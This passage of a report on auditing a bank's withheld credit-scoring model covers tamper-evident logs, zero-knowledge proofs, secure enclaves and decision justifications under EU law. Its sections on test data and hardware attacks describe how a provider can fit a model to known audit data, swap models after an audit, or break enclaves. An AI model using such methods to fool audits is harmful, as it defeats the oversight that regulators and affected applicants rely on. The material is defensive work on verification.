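### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

An applicant may want to confirm that the log contains her refusal, but she has no right to read other applicants' entries. With a hash chain, the bank could prove that her refusal is in the log by sending her the fingerprints of all the later entries. For the first entry of the year, that means nearly 40,000 fingerprints, or about 1.3 megabytes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter.

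In a log of four entries with fingerprints A, B, C and D, the bank hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get a single fingerprint, the root, which it publishes. To prove to an applicant that the entry with fingerprint C is in the log, the bank gives her D and AB, which make up an inclusion proof. She hashes her own entry to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, and hashes AB with CD. If the result matches the published root, her entry is in the log.

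Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Fifteen levels can hold 32,768 entries and sixteen can hold 65,536, so a proof for a log of 40,000 decisions needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains all of the older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the bank adds entries E and F to the four above. It hashes them together to get EF, then hashes the old root with EF to get the new root. A regulator who kept the old root needs only EF to repeat the last step. If the bank had altered or removed one of the first four entries, it could not produce a value that gives the new root when hashed with the old one.

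The best working precedent is Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper of Google specified in 2013. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and a wrongly issued certificate could let a criminal impersonate a bank. Certificates therefore go into public logs built as Merkle trees, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject new public certificates that lack signed receipts from these logs. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Thawte, owned by Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google never requested.

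Certificate logs are an imperfect precedent because anyone can read them, which lets website owners look for false certificates in their own names, whereas the bank can publish only the root of its log. Applicants can check their own entries, but an auditor has to check the rest. The bank could also give applicants one root and the regulator another, each with valid proofs. To prevent this, it should publish the root where both will see it.

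A tamper-evident log also detects accidental errors. In 2021 a single wrong bit appeared in a certificate log run by DigiCert, possibly through a hardware fault. The log no longer matched the root that DigiCert had signed, and nobody could repair it. The bank should keep verified backups and agree with its regulator how to close a damaged log and start a new one.

### What the integrity checks cost

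Measurements suggest that computing time is no reason to avoid a hash chain. In Nakrani's tests, AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds to record an event, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add it to an ordinary list. At that rate, recording 40,000 decisions takes less than a second. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

*AuditableLLM* measured the time and storage needed to log changes to a model during training, using a small Llama model on one workstation. Logging added 3.4 milliseconds (5.7%) to each training step, almost all of it spent calculating fingerprints. Each record took up about 611 bytes, or 153 when compressed. If the bank's entries were as small, a year of decisions would fill about 24 megabytes.

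Both projects also tested their logs by deliberately altering them. AuditWeave detected all 2,000 edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions, and *AuditableLLM* detected all 60 alterations. Nakrani rightly treats this as a check on the software, since the mathematics already implies that such changes would be detected. Neither test covered an administrator who alters the log and then recalculates the whole chain.

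The larger burden is probably staff time. Software can record a deployment, but someone has to write down why it was acceptable, and neither project measured how long that takes.

### Asking questions of the log

The bank should let most people ask a few fixed questions, such as "which version scored this application?" or "what changed between these two dates?", rather than search the log freely. The permission table described earlier determines who may ask what, so an applicant, for example, can retrieve only her own entry.

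The log should record each query made to it, with the name of the person who asked, a case number and a description of what the system returned. Ojewale and colleagues recommend this for exported evidence, and argue that access to logs must be open to audit too. Otherwise, employees could use the log to look up their neighbours' finances undetected.

Permitted answers can together reveal too much. Someone with enough exact scores could copy the vendor's model, so the bank should limit how many scores anyone can retrieve and give approximate values where these are enough.

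Totals can also expose individuals. Suppose a search of the log shows that a branch refused 12 applicants on one day, and a second search that leaves out people over 60 shows 11. Anyone who knows that only one person over 60 applied can tell that the bank refused that person. A rule against reporting on groups smaller than ten would not help, because both groups are larger than that. The bank could add small random errors to its totals, or use the record of queries to block any query that would expose someone when combined with an earlier one.

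### From a complaint to an approval

In September 2026, the woman who filed application 7Q4M complains that the bank refused her unfairly. A risk officer opens a case and works backwards from the decision.

| Question | Event found | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model scored the application? | DecisionMade, 14 April 2026 | Version 2, with a score of 612 against a cut-off of 620 |
| When did that version go live? | DeploymentCompleted, 5 January 2026 | On that date, for all retail loans |
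| Who approved it? | Approval, 18 December 2025 | The head of credit risk, citing the vendor's overall accuracy figures |
| Did anyone waive a check? | RiskWaiver, 18 December 2025 | The head of credit risk postponed the comparison of approval rates by group to 30 June, because the vendor would not release its results |
| Did the comparison take place? | None | No attestation in the log |

The risk officer now knows who approved version 2 and that the bank went ahead with no record of the comparison most relevant to the complaint. Either nobody made the comparison by 30 June or nobody recorded it, and the head of credit risk must explain which. Risk officers probably report to the head of credit risk, so someone outside the department should take over the case.

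Part of the audit trail is in the vendor's records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies which won't share their logs can exchange signed pointers, which give the location of an entry and a few harmless details. The bank's log could hold a pointer to the vendor's entry for the release of version 2, with the fingerprint of the vendor's test report. If the regulator later obtains the report, it can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the vendor has not substituted a more flattering report.

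Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a log establishes the order of events but not their causes, so none of this shows that version 2 caused the refusal. The applicant might also have scored 612 under version 1. To find out, the bank would have to run her application through the old model.

### How long to keep the log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, the provider has to work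 out what records are enough.

Official guidance is scarce. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards planned for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

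These duties start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, along with the Act's other high-risk requirements, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by the safety laws in section A of Annex I. Systems already on the market may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that this year's amendment clarified the grace period in Article 111(2), which exempts these systems until their design changes significantly. If the vendor keeps selling version 2 unchanged, the bank may still need to secure its logs by contract well after 2027.

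A six-month retention period is too short for the bank. The applicant complained five months after her refusal, and the approval she needed to find was already nine months old. An auditor comparing a year of version 1 with a year of version 2 would need records from both years. A sensible minimum is the time limit for legal claims, with approvals and waivers kept for as long as anyone can challenge a decision that relied on them. Jenkins and colleagues also recommend separate retention rules for routine data and regulatory evidence.

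### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, but not while the bank is legally required to keep the data or needs them for a legal claim. Once those reasons lapse, the bank must delete the data. If the chain contains the data themselves, deleting them makes the log look tampered with.

The usual solution is to keep the details of each decision in an ordinary database and put only their fingerprint in the chain. When the bank has to delete the details, it leaves the fingerprint in place. The chain still passes its checks, but nobody can verify what the deleted details were. The European Data Protection Board's 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains address the same difficulty and advise against storing readable personal data on the chain.

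A plain fingerprint isn't enough, because people can guess the details behind it. Living adults have only about 30,000 possible dates of birth, and a laptop can hash all of them in a fraction of a second. The bank should therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. It stores the salt with the details and later deletes both, including from its backups, so that nobody can test a guess.

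The bank can also remove whole sections of an old log. *AuditableLLM* recommends first giving an outside party the fingerprint at the point of the cut, to serve as a checkpoint. Reviewers can then check the remaining entries from that checkpoint.

### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones, and Nakrani's guarantees assume that the entries were accurate when written. *AuditableLLM* concedes that a dishonest provider could train a model without logging anything, then invent a consistent history that ends with the same model. Storing regular copies of the log outside the provider's control would make this harder, because the provider would have to invent the history during training. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, could rule out some false claims about the computation.

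Omitting an entry can be easier than falsifying one. If the bank never logs a refusal, the log has no broken link to reveal it. Certificate logs deal with this by issuing signed receipts, and the bank could give one to each person who applies. An applicant whose receipt has no matching entry could then prove the omission.

Records kept by someone with a different interest can also reveal missing entries. If the vendor charges per score and bills for 40,000, but the log contains only 39,940 decisions, the bank has to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, such as applicants who withdrew. Neither method would catch a loan officer who records "income not verified" when the real reason was something else.

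### How logging changes the work it records

People may also behave differently once they know that someone is keeping a record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) takes Philip Agre's observation from the 1990s that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it, and applies it to the records that organisations keep to answer for their algorithms. In one of its examples, employers began to count how often staff swiped their badges at the office, and some people swiped in and went home. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

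To see whether record-keeping for algorithmic systems has similar effects, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 people with software experience through Prolific, an online survey platform, and surveyed 100 who said they had worked with or managed such systems. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

| What respondents reported | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
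| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87 |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system | 74 |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| It keeps records for legal or regulatory compliance | 31 |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58 |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22 |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |
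| Possible reuse of the data is a concern | 18 |

Of the 58 who reported a change in their organisation, 50 thought it was for the better. Some said that colleagues had become more careful and documented more. Others described staff who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". One respondent had seen people alter large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then change everything back after the audit.

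The survey shows that these things happen, but it is weak evidence of how often. The respondents were paid volunteers describing their colleagues, and nobody compared the same workplaces before and after record-keeping began. It is still striking that more organisations used the records to monitor staff than to comply with the law.

A tamper-evident log would have exposed the trick with the performance targets, because it would have kept both sets of changes. It would not reveal that an employee had delayed an entry or chosen a flattering category from the start, and people have more reason to do that when their pay depends on the record. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that limit the use of such records for monitoring workers, and regular checks that the categories still describe the work. For the bank, this means keeping the log out of routine performance reviews. A manager who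 wants to see how long an officer had a file open should have to provide a case number, like anyone else.

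## Proving claims about a model without revealing it

The bank's log records version 2 as the model that scored application 7Q4M, but the bank has only the vendor's word for that. The vendor can support such a claim in three ways while keeping the weights secret. It can publish a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the vendor to one set of weights. It can supply a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced a given score. Or it can run the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read.

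| Technique | What the vendor sees of the auditor's tests | What the auditor sees of the model | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Every test application | A fingerprint, until someone inspects the weights | That the vendor runs the model it committed to |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Every test application | The fingerprint, the proved result and often the architecture | The cryptography and the proof software |
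| Secure enclave | Only what both sides agree to release | Only what both sides agree to release | The chip maker, the software in the enclave and whoever can physically reach the machine |

### Committing to the weights

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) calls the two properties of a commitment binding and hiding. Binding means that the vendor cannot find a second set of weights that fits the same fingerprint. Hiding means that nobody can learn anything about the weights from the fingerprint. A hash provides binding, and adding a salt provides hiding.

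Suppose the vendor publishes the fingerprint of version 2 on 5 January, the day it goes live. In September an auditor wants to know whether version 2 approves group B less often than group A. The auditor submits 2,100 applications, half from each group, and records the scores. The auditor then hashes the weights under supervision at the vendor's premises and runs the same applications through them. If the hash differs from the January fingerprint, the vendor has supplied the wrong weights. If it matches but the scores differ, something other than the committed model answered the auditor's queries.

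A commitment is therefore of little use until somebody can inspect the weights, and it covers only what the vendor hashed. A credit score also depends on how the software scales debts or fills in a missing income, and the vendor could change those steps without touching the weights. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues avoid part of this problem in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) by hashing the weights together with the compiled calculation and its lookup tables. The bank should ask the vendor to hash the data preparation steps as well.

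### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor no longer needs to visit. The vendor proves that

C(x, w) = y

where C is the scoring calculation, x is an application that both sides can see, y is its score and w is the secret set of weights. The proof also ties w to the January fingerprint, so the vendor cannot substitute other weights.

The vendor's software rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, which wrap around at a very large prime as hours do on a clock. It handles other steps, such as turning negative values into zero, by looking up the answer in a fixed table. It then encodes the intermediate values as polynomials and commits to them. Certain equations between these polynomials hold at every point if every step is right, but fail at almost every point if one step is wrong, because two different polynomials of degree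 d can agree at no more than d points.

The auditor therefore needs to check only a few random points. If the polynomials have degree one million and there are 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, a false calculation has less than a one in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing one check. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials keep the checked values from revealing the weights. Most systems derive the random points from a hash of the vendor's commitments, so the vendor cannot pick points where a false calculation would pass, and a regulator can check the finished proof months later.

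The vendor could also prove that the approval gap between groups A and B across the auditor's 2,100 applications is at most three percentage points, without revealing any individual score. There are 1,050 applicants in each group. At the rates the bank has seen, version 2 would approve 651 in group A and 588 in group B. That is a gap of six points, so the vendor could not produce a valid proof.

### A credit-risk audit

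Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework for running such proofs and applied it to an example similar to the bank's, in which a financial institution must show an audit firm that its credit risk scores come from the approved model. The institution's staff first record the purpose of the audit, the model and stage it concerns, and the proof system they have chosen. They also record which of five desirable properties that system lacks and why they accept this. The software then sets up the proof, generates the keys, produces the proof and checks it.

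The audit firm receives the proof, a key for checking it, and fingerprints of the model and the approved test data. It still has to find out where the test data came from and whether the proved statement is the one the regulator cares about.

The example lacks resistance to quantum computers, which could eventually let someone forge a proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this because they expect the proof to matter for only five to ten years. A bank that may have to defend a decision for longer could use a hash-based system, though its proofs are larger and slower to check.

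The framework's speed is encouraging for a bank. On a desktop computer, it took 0.74 seconds to prove one output of a neural network with 7,800 parameters, built for German credit data. Checking the proof took 0.15 seconds, and the proof file was 21 kilobytes. Calculating the output without a proof took 6.7 microseconds, so proving it took about 110,000 times as long. Even so, the vendor could prove all 2,100 of the auditor's scores in under half an hour.

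These proofs cover a version of the model with rounded numbers. The rounding error can reach 0.1%, or about 0.6 points on a score of 620. An error that size would not have changed the result for application 7Q4M, which scored 612, but it could reverse a decision right at the cut-off. The vendor can avoid the problem by using the rounded model for live decisions too.

### A proof for every decision

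These proofs would not stop the vendor from switching models after the audit, because they cover the committed files and not the running service. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". Comparing live scores with audited ones may raise suspicion of a switch, but the vendor can prove that the audited model produced each score by sending a proof with it.

Proving the bank's decisions would take surprisingly little computing time. If the vendor's model resembles the German one, a single desktop computer could prove 40,000 decisions a year in about eight hours. The framework's overhead adds roughly half a second per proof, bringing the total to about 14 hours. The bank could check every proof in under two hours and store them all in less than a gigabyte. It should ask for these proofs in the licence.

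Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest sampling for services with heavier traffic. The provider links all its answers in a hash chain and proves only a random fraction of them. It must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the auditor has chosen. If a provider used another model for 1% of 40,000 decisions, an auditor who demanded proofs for 400 decisions chosen at random would have about a 98% chance of including at least one made by the other model.

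Even a complete set of proofs covers only the vendor's part of the decision, not what the loan officer enters into the model or does with the score.

### Proving times for larger models

Some earlier systems tried to prove how a model was trained. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one of them, ZKAudit, from 2024. The provider first committed to its training data and weights and proved that training on the data had produced the weights. Auditors could then ask for any calculation on the committed data and model, and the provider would return the answer with a proof. This is a more powerful audit than checking single outputs, because an auditor could search the training data for copyrighted material without seeing the data.

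It was also very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 328 seconds for one training step on an image model with 3.5 million parameters. At that rate, a thousand steps would take almost four days. Kaizen, another system from 2024, needed 882 seconds per step for a model with 10 million parameters.

Liang and colleagues leave training out of the proof, so the time it takes no longer depends on how long the training took. The developer of a language model commits to the finished weights, the auditor picks test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them.

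| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | One credit-risk output | 7,800 | 0.74 s | 0.15 s |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | One image classification | 3.5 million | 7.8 s | Not reported |
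| zkLLM | One language-model inference | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Liang and colleagues | Predictions on 512 tokens of text | 13 billion | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

The systems ran on different hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. Liang and colleagues also timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers, and added up the results instead of timing one complete proof. If their figure is right, a test of 1,000 passages on the largest model would take one data-centre GPU about 36 hours. That is practical for an occasional audit but far too slow for a chatbot that has to prove each reply.

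Other researchers are trying to reduce proving time. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so many machines can work on it at once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured the zkLLM figures in the table, proposes opening a small part of the computation for inspection instead of proving all of it. The provider can commit to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, and checking takes 12 milliseconds. But the method reveals some internal values and weights. It also assumes that such values can be used to tell different models apart, which is an empirical claim, not a mathematical guarantee.

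### Test data the vendor has already seen

A valid proof that a model passed a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere if the vendor built it to pass that test. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can train a model that does well on those data and badly on other data. One such model was over 99% accurate in the audit and less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. In another experiment, models showed almost no gap between men and women on the audit data and an almost total gap on other data.

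The cryptography worked in these experiments. A proof of honest training would not have helped, because the provider chose the training data. Common statistical tests for differences between the training and audit data did not reliably detect the trick either. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the scheme allowed public test data or did not specify when the provider had to commit.

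The remedy is to fix the order of events. The provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws a fresh random sample, and only then does the provider produce the proof. For an accuracy audit, Luck and colleagues bound the probability of a wrong verdict by

2e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the number of test cases and δ is the safety margin. Suppose the bank will tolerate errors in 10% of cases and sets δ at two percentage points. The auditor passes the model if it errs in at most 12% of the sample, and can then be confident that its true error rate is no higher than 14%. With 10,000 cases, the probability of a wrong verdict is below one in 1,000. Halving the margin to one point requires 40,000 cases. This is more demanding than the sample sizes in the earlier audit, partly because the bound tolerates far fewer wrong verdicts.

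The auditor can draw the sample from applications the bank received after 5 January. The vendor committed to version 2 on that date, so it could not have fitted the model to them.

Accuracy is harder to test than approval rates. The bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its records cannot show how often it refused people who would have repaid. A proof of accuracy based on those records would be valid, but it would not cover refused applicants such as the woman who filed application 7Q4M.

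The choice of measure can also mislead. A model could approve 60% of each group while choosing reliable borrowers in group A and almost random ones in group B. The vendor could prove that the approval gap was zero, yet the model would still reject creditworthy people in group B. Someone who understands both lending and cryptography has to decide which measure matters before the vendor proves anything.

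### Keeping the auditor's tests secret

The vendor computes the zero-knowledge proof, so in the systems described above it has to see the test data. This spoils the data for later audits. The bank can replace its sample with new applications, but organisations that test language models may have spent months writing their questions. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from the privacy software nonprofit OpenMined, describes the usual dilemma, in which either the developer hands over its model or the evaluator shows the test to the company being tested.

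Test questions can end up in later training data even if everyone is honest. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 language models.

A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key. It also uses a secret signing key, which the manufacturer vouches for, to sign a fingerprint of the software running inside. This signed report, called an attestation, lets each side check what the enclave will do before sending it anything. The fingerprint is most useful if outsiders can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same fingerprint.

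An audit of the bank's model would go like this:

1. The auditor and the vendor agree on a program that runs the model on the test applications and releases only the approval rate for each group.
2. A cloud company that neither of them controls starts an enclave with that program, and both check the attestation.
3. The auditor sends the 2,100 applications and the vendor sends the weights, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
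4. The program checks the weights against the January fingerprint, runs the test and releases two numbers, 62% and 56%.
5. The enclave shuts down and its memory is lost.

The vendor never learns who was in the sample, and the auditor never sees the weights. But the result again does not cover the model in daily use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the live model, which also runs in an enclave. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its test result. A vendor could attach one to every credit score.

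*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes the same approach for software that helps public bodies assess grant applications. It cites a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and publishes a list of the approved models, software and standing instructions.

Early costs were high. Schnabl and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion parameters in an enclave without a graphics processor. The model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens to run, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and produced fewer than two tokens a second. They had to compress the model to fit it in memory, and the compressed version answered 51% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the original. An audit of the compressed version would therefore not have described the original exactly.

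### Enclave pilots with outside evaluators

In 2024 OpenMined ran a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests, so neither side risked any secrets. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computation took only 71 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving it.

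In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud. The nonprofit AVERI tested it with unused questions from a safety benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither tester saw the model's weights or revealed its questions to Google.

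Each side also had code it wanted to keep secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting either party hide parts of its program, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google could not fully meet this condition because rewriting the model to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore accepted leaving some of Google's code uninspected.

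Google also owned both the model and the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, because the build uses private signing keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. The pilot shows that a major developer will put a commercial model through such a process, but AVERI still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Using an outside cloud company and an independent verification service would be an obvious improvement.

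Computing time should be less of an obstacle than it was for Schnabl and colleagues. The report on the Gemini test cites Nvidia's figure of less than 5% extra computation, but does not measure it independently. It identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. More trials may follow, as NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

### Attacks on the hardware

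An enclave is only as secure as its chip. Schnabl and colleagues list several kinds of attack that researchers have demonstrated. In some, the attacker infers secrets from side effects such as timing. In another, the attacker tampers with a memory module so that two addresses lead to the same place, which gives access to data that the processor is meant to protect.

An attacker with physical access to a machine can break an Intel enclave without Intel's help. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered keys that Intel enclaves use to sign attestations, and anyone with such a key could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. Trask and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude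 to break an enclave.

The machine's location therefore matters a great deal. The vendor has the strongest motive to read the tests in the bank's audit, and hosting the enclave would also give it the best opportunity. A cloud company with no stake in the result is a safer host. The auditor should also reject attestations from chips with outdated firmware, since manufacturers can repair some flaws with updates.

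*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that when a larger model runs on many chips, trusted output from one chip may give auditors too little information about the model. The timing of communication between the chips can also leak information.

The auditor could repeat the test on enclaves from different manufacturers. A false result would then go unnoticed only if every enclave produced it, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that the failure of any one enclave would expose the weights and the test data. The bank would do better to use zero-knowledge proofs for the scores and a single enclave only for tests that must stay secret. If someone broke into that enclave, the bank would need new test applications, but its proofs would still be valid.

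## Justifying individual decisions from a withheld model

The vendor can prove that version 2 gave application 7Q4M a score of 612, but the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and whether it should have. An explanation describes how an output arose, for example that her score was lower because loan repayments took up a large share of her income. A justification gives reasons the decision was acceptable. The bank might show that people with her score often fail to repay, that it applies the same cut-off to everyone and that a qualified person looked at her file.

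A bank can explain a refusal accurately without being able to justify it. If its model marked people down for their postcode, an accurate explanation would show that the bank had no good reason to refuse them. A bank could also defend its cut-off well and still be wrong about why an applicant fell below it.

Müller argues that the aim is for the people who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it, not for the system to explain its own reasoning, which would take far more moral autonomy than people now attribute to such systems. How much they should explain depends on the stakes. Müller also points out that humans are not very good at explaining their own decisions, and cites other researchers who see a double standard in asking more of machines. A bank, for example, can avoid that double standard by asking its loan officers for reasons too.

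### A template for one refused loan

A justification template is a fixed set of fields that someone must fill in to explain and defend a decision. Its main advantage over a free-form letter is that a missing answer leaves a visible gap. The table shows how the bank might reply to the complaint about application 7Q4M in September 2026, with one version for the applicant and one for an auditor.

| Field | Version for the applicant | Version for the auditor |
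|---|---|---|
| Decision | We refused your loan application on 14 April 2026. | Refusal of application 7Q4M; log entry 11207 |
| Model version | We used version 2 of a credit score from an outside company. You scored 612 and needed 620. | Version 2, live since 5 January 2026; fingerprint of the weights; vendor's proof of the score |
| Main factors | Loan repayments took €1,150 of your €2,500 monthly income. You had been in your job for seven months. | Compared with a typical applicant: repayments −26.5 points, time in job −11.5 points; method used |
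| Rule or policy applied | We do not lend when we expect more than 8 in 100 similar borrowers to default. | Lending policy, section 4; limit 8%, estimate for this application 8.9%; evidence for the limit |
| Human reviewer and authority | A loan officer read your file and could have approved the loan, but did not. | Staff number 2281; may override scores from 600 to 619 by recording a reason; did not do so |
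| Known limits | The score is less reliable for people who changed jobs recently. We have no record of checking whether version 2 treats different groups fairly. | Error rates by time in job; group comparison due by 30 June but missing from the log; approval gap up from three to six percentage points |
| What the bank withheld, and why | The formula, which is the vendor's trade secret. You can ask the data protection authority to review this. | Register entries for the weights and borrower records (both stand) and for test results by group (fails) |
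| What would change the outcome | With repayments of €1,000 a month and everything else the same, you would have scored 621. | The altered applications and their scores, so that the auditor can repeat the test |
| How to appeal | Write to us by 31 October. Someone who played no part in the decision will review it and can approve the loan. | Name and powers of the reviewer; number and results of this year's appeals |

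A generic refusal might read: "Your application did not meet our lending criteria. We use an advanced automated system and cannot give further details for commercial reasons." It states the decision and hints at a trade secret, but leaves every other field blank. Herrera and Calderón describe a similar failure in an imagined university system, where rejected applicants who appeal learn only that their score was below the threshold, not how the software treated their essays and reference letters.

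The difference matters most when the bank has made a mistake. Suppose the applicant had paid off a car loan in March, but the bank's data still included the €200 monthly repayment. The fuller reply would let her notice that €1,150 was too high and send proof that her repayments were actually €950, which was low enough for her to reach the cut-off. The generic refusal would give her no reason to suspect an error.

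The bank can complete both versions without seeing the weights. It can find out what would change the outcome by submitting altered copies of her application to version 2, which requires only query access. The licence should allow these queries free of charge, because the bank will be tempted to skip them if it has to pay.

A completed template can still show that a justification is weak. Because the group comparison is missing, the bank can defend its cut-off but can't yet show that the score is a fair way to apply it.

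### Technical and plain explanations

The template's two columns follow a distinction that Biecek and Samek proposed in 2024 and Herrera and Calderón built into their LoBOX framework. RED explanations, short for "research, explore, debug", help developers and auditors find faults. They include error diagnostics and estimates of how much each input mattered. BLUE explanations, loosely short for "responsible, legal, trust, ethics", help people outside the organisation understand and challenge a decision. They include reasons in everyday language and instructions for an appeal.

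Herrera and Calderón illustrate the distinction with an imagined health agency. Its triage model gives low priority to a 62-year-old with chronic kidney disease and intermittent high blood pressure, which looks wrong to the doctor. A RED analysis with the SHAP tool shows that the model gave too little weight to the patient's reduced kidney function. The training data included younger patients with similar laboratory results who had often recovered without treatment. The doctor overrides the model and refers the patient, and an ethics board later reviews the case. Patients and their advocates receive BLUE explanations with a summary of the main factors and instructions for appealing.

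SHAP can estimate that kidney function had little influence on the result, but someone would have to examine the training data to learn about the younger patients. A hospital that licensed the model from a vendor that withholds this data might therefore see that the model was wrong without learning why. The doctor's knowledge matters more here than the software, since the doctor had reason to question the result before anyone ran the analysis.

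Herrera and Calderón group regulators with the public as an audience for BLUE explanations. This seems a mistake in the bank's case, because a regulator who receives only the plain version can't check it. Some applicants will also want more detail. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* recommends preparing several layers of explanation and providing the more technical ones on request, but warns that keeping them consistent is hard. The bank can reduce the risk of inconsistency by generating both versions from the same record.

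### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The leading European ruling on such explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind its assessment. The company had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" to produce her score. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, because it had neither given her meaningful information nor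 adequately explained why it couldn't.

CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision. The city refused because it considered that the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert said it should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said it should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. She had good reason to check, since the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

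The Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required, and in February 2025 the Court held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let the person see which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, and the company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, as the template does. The company also had to explain any difference between its real assessment and what it had told her.

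A company that claims the disputed information is a trade secret or contains other people's personal data must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR.

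This is a sensible division of labour for withheld models. The applicant gets an explanation she can use, and someone bound by professional secrecy can inspect the formula. But it relies on an authority with the skills to tell whether the explanation is true, and it can be slow. In CK's case, the ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court first decided in her favour.

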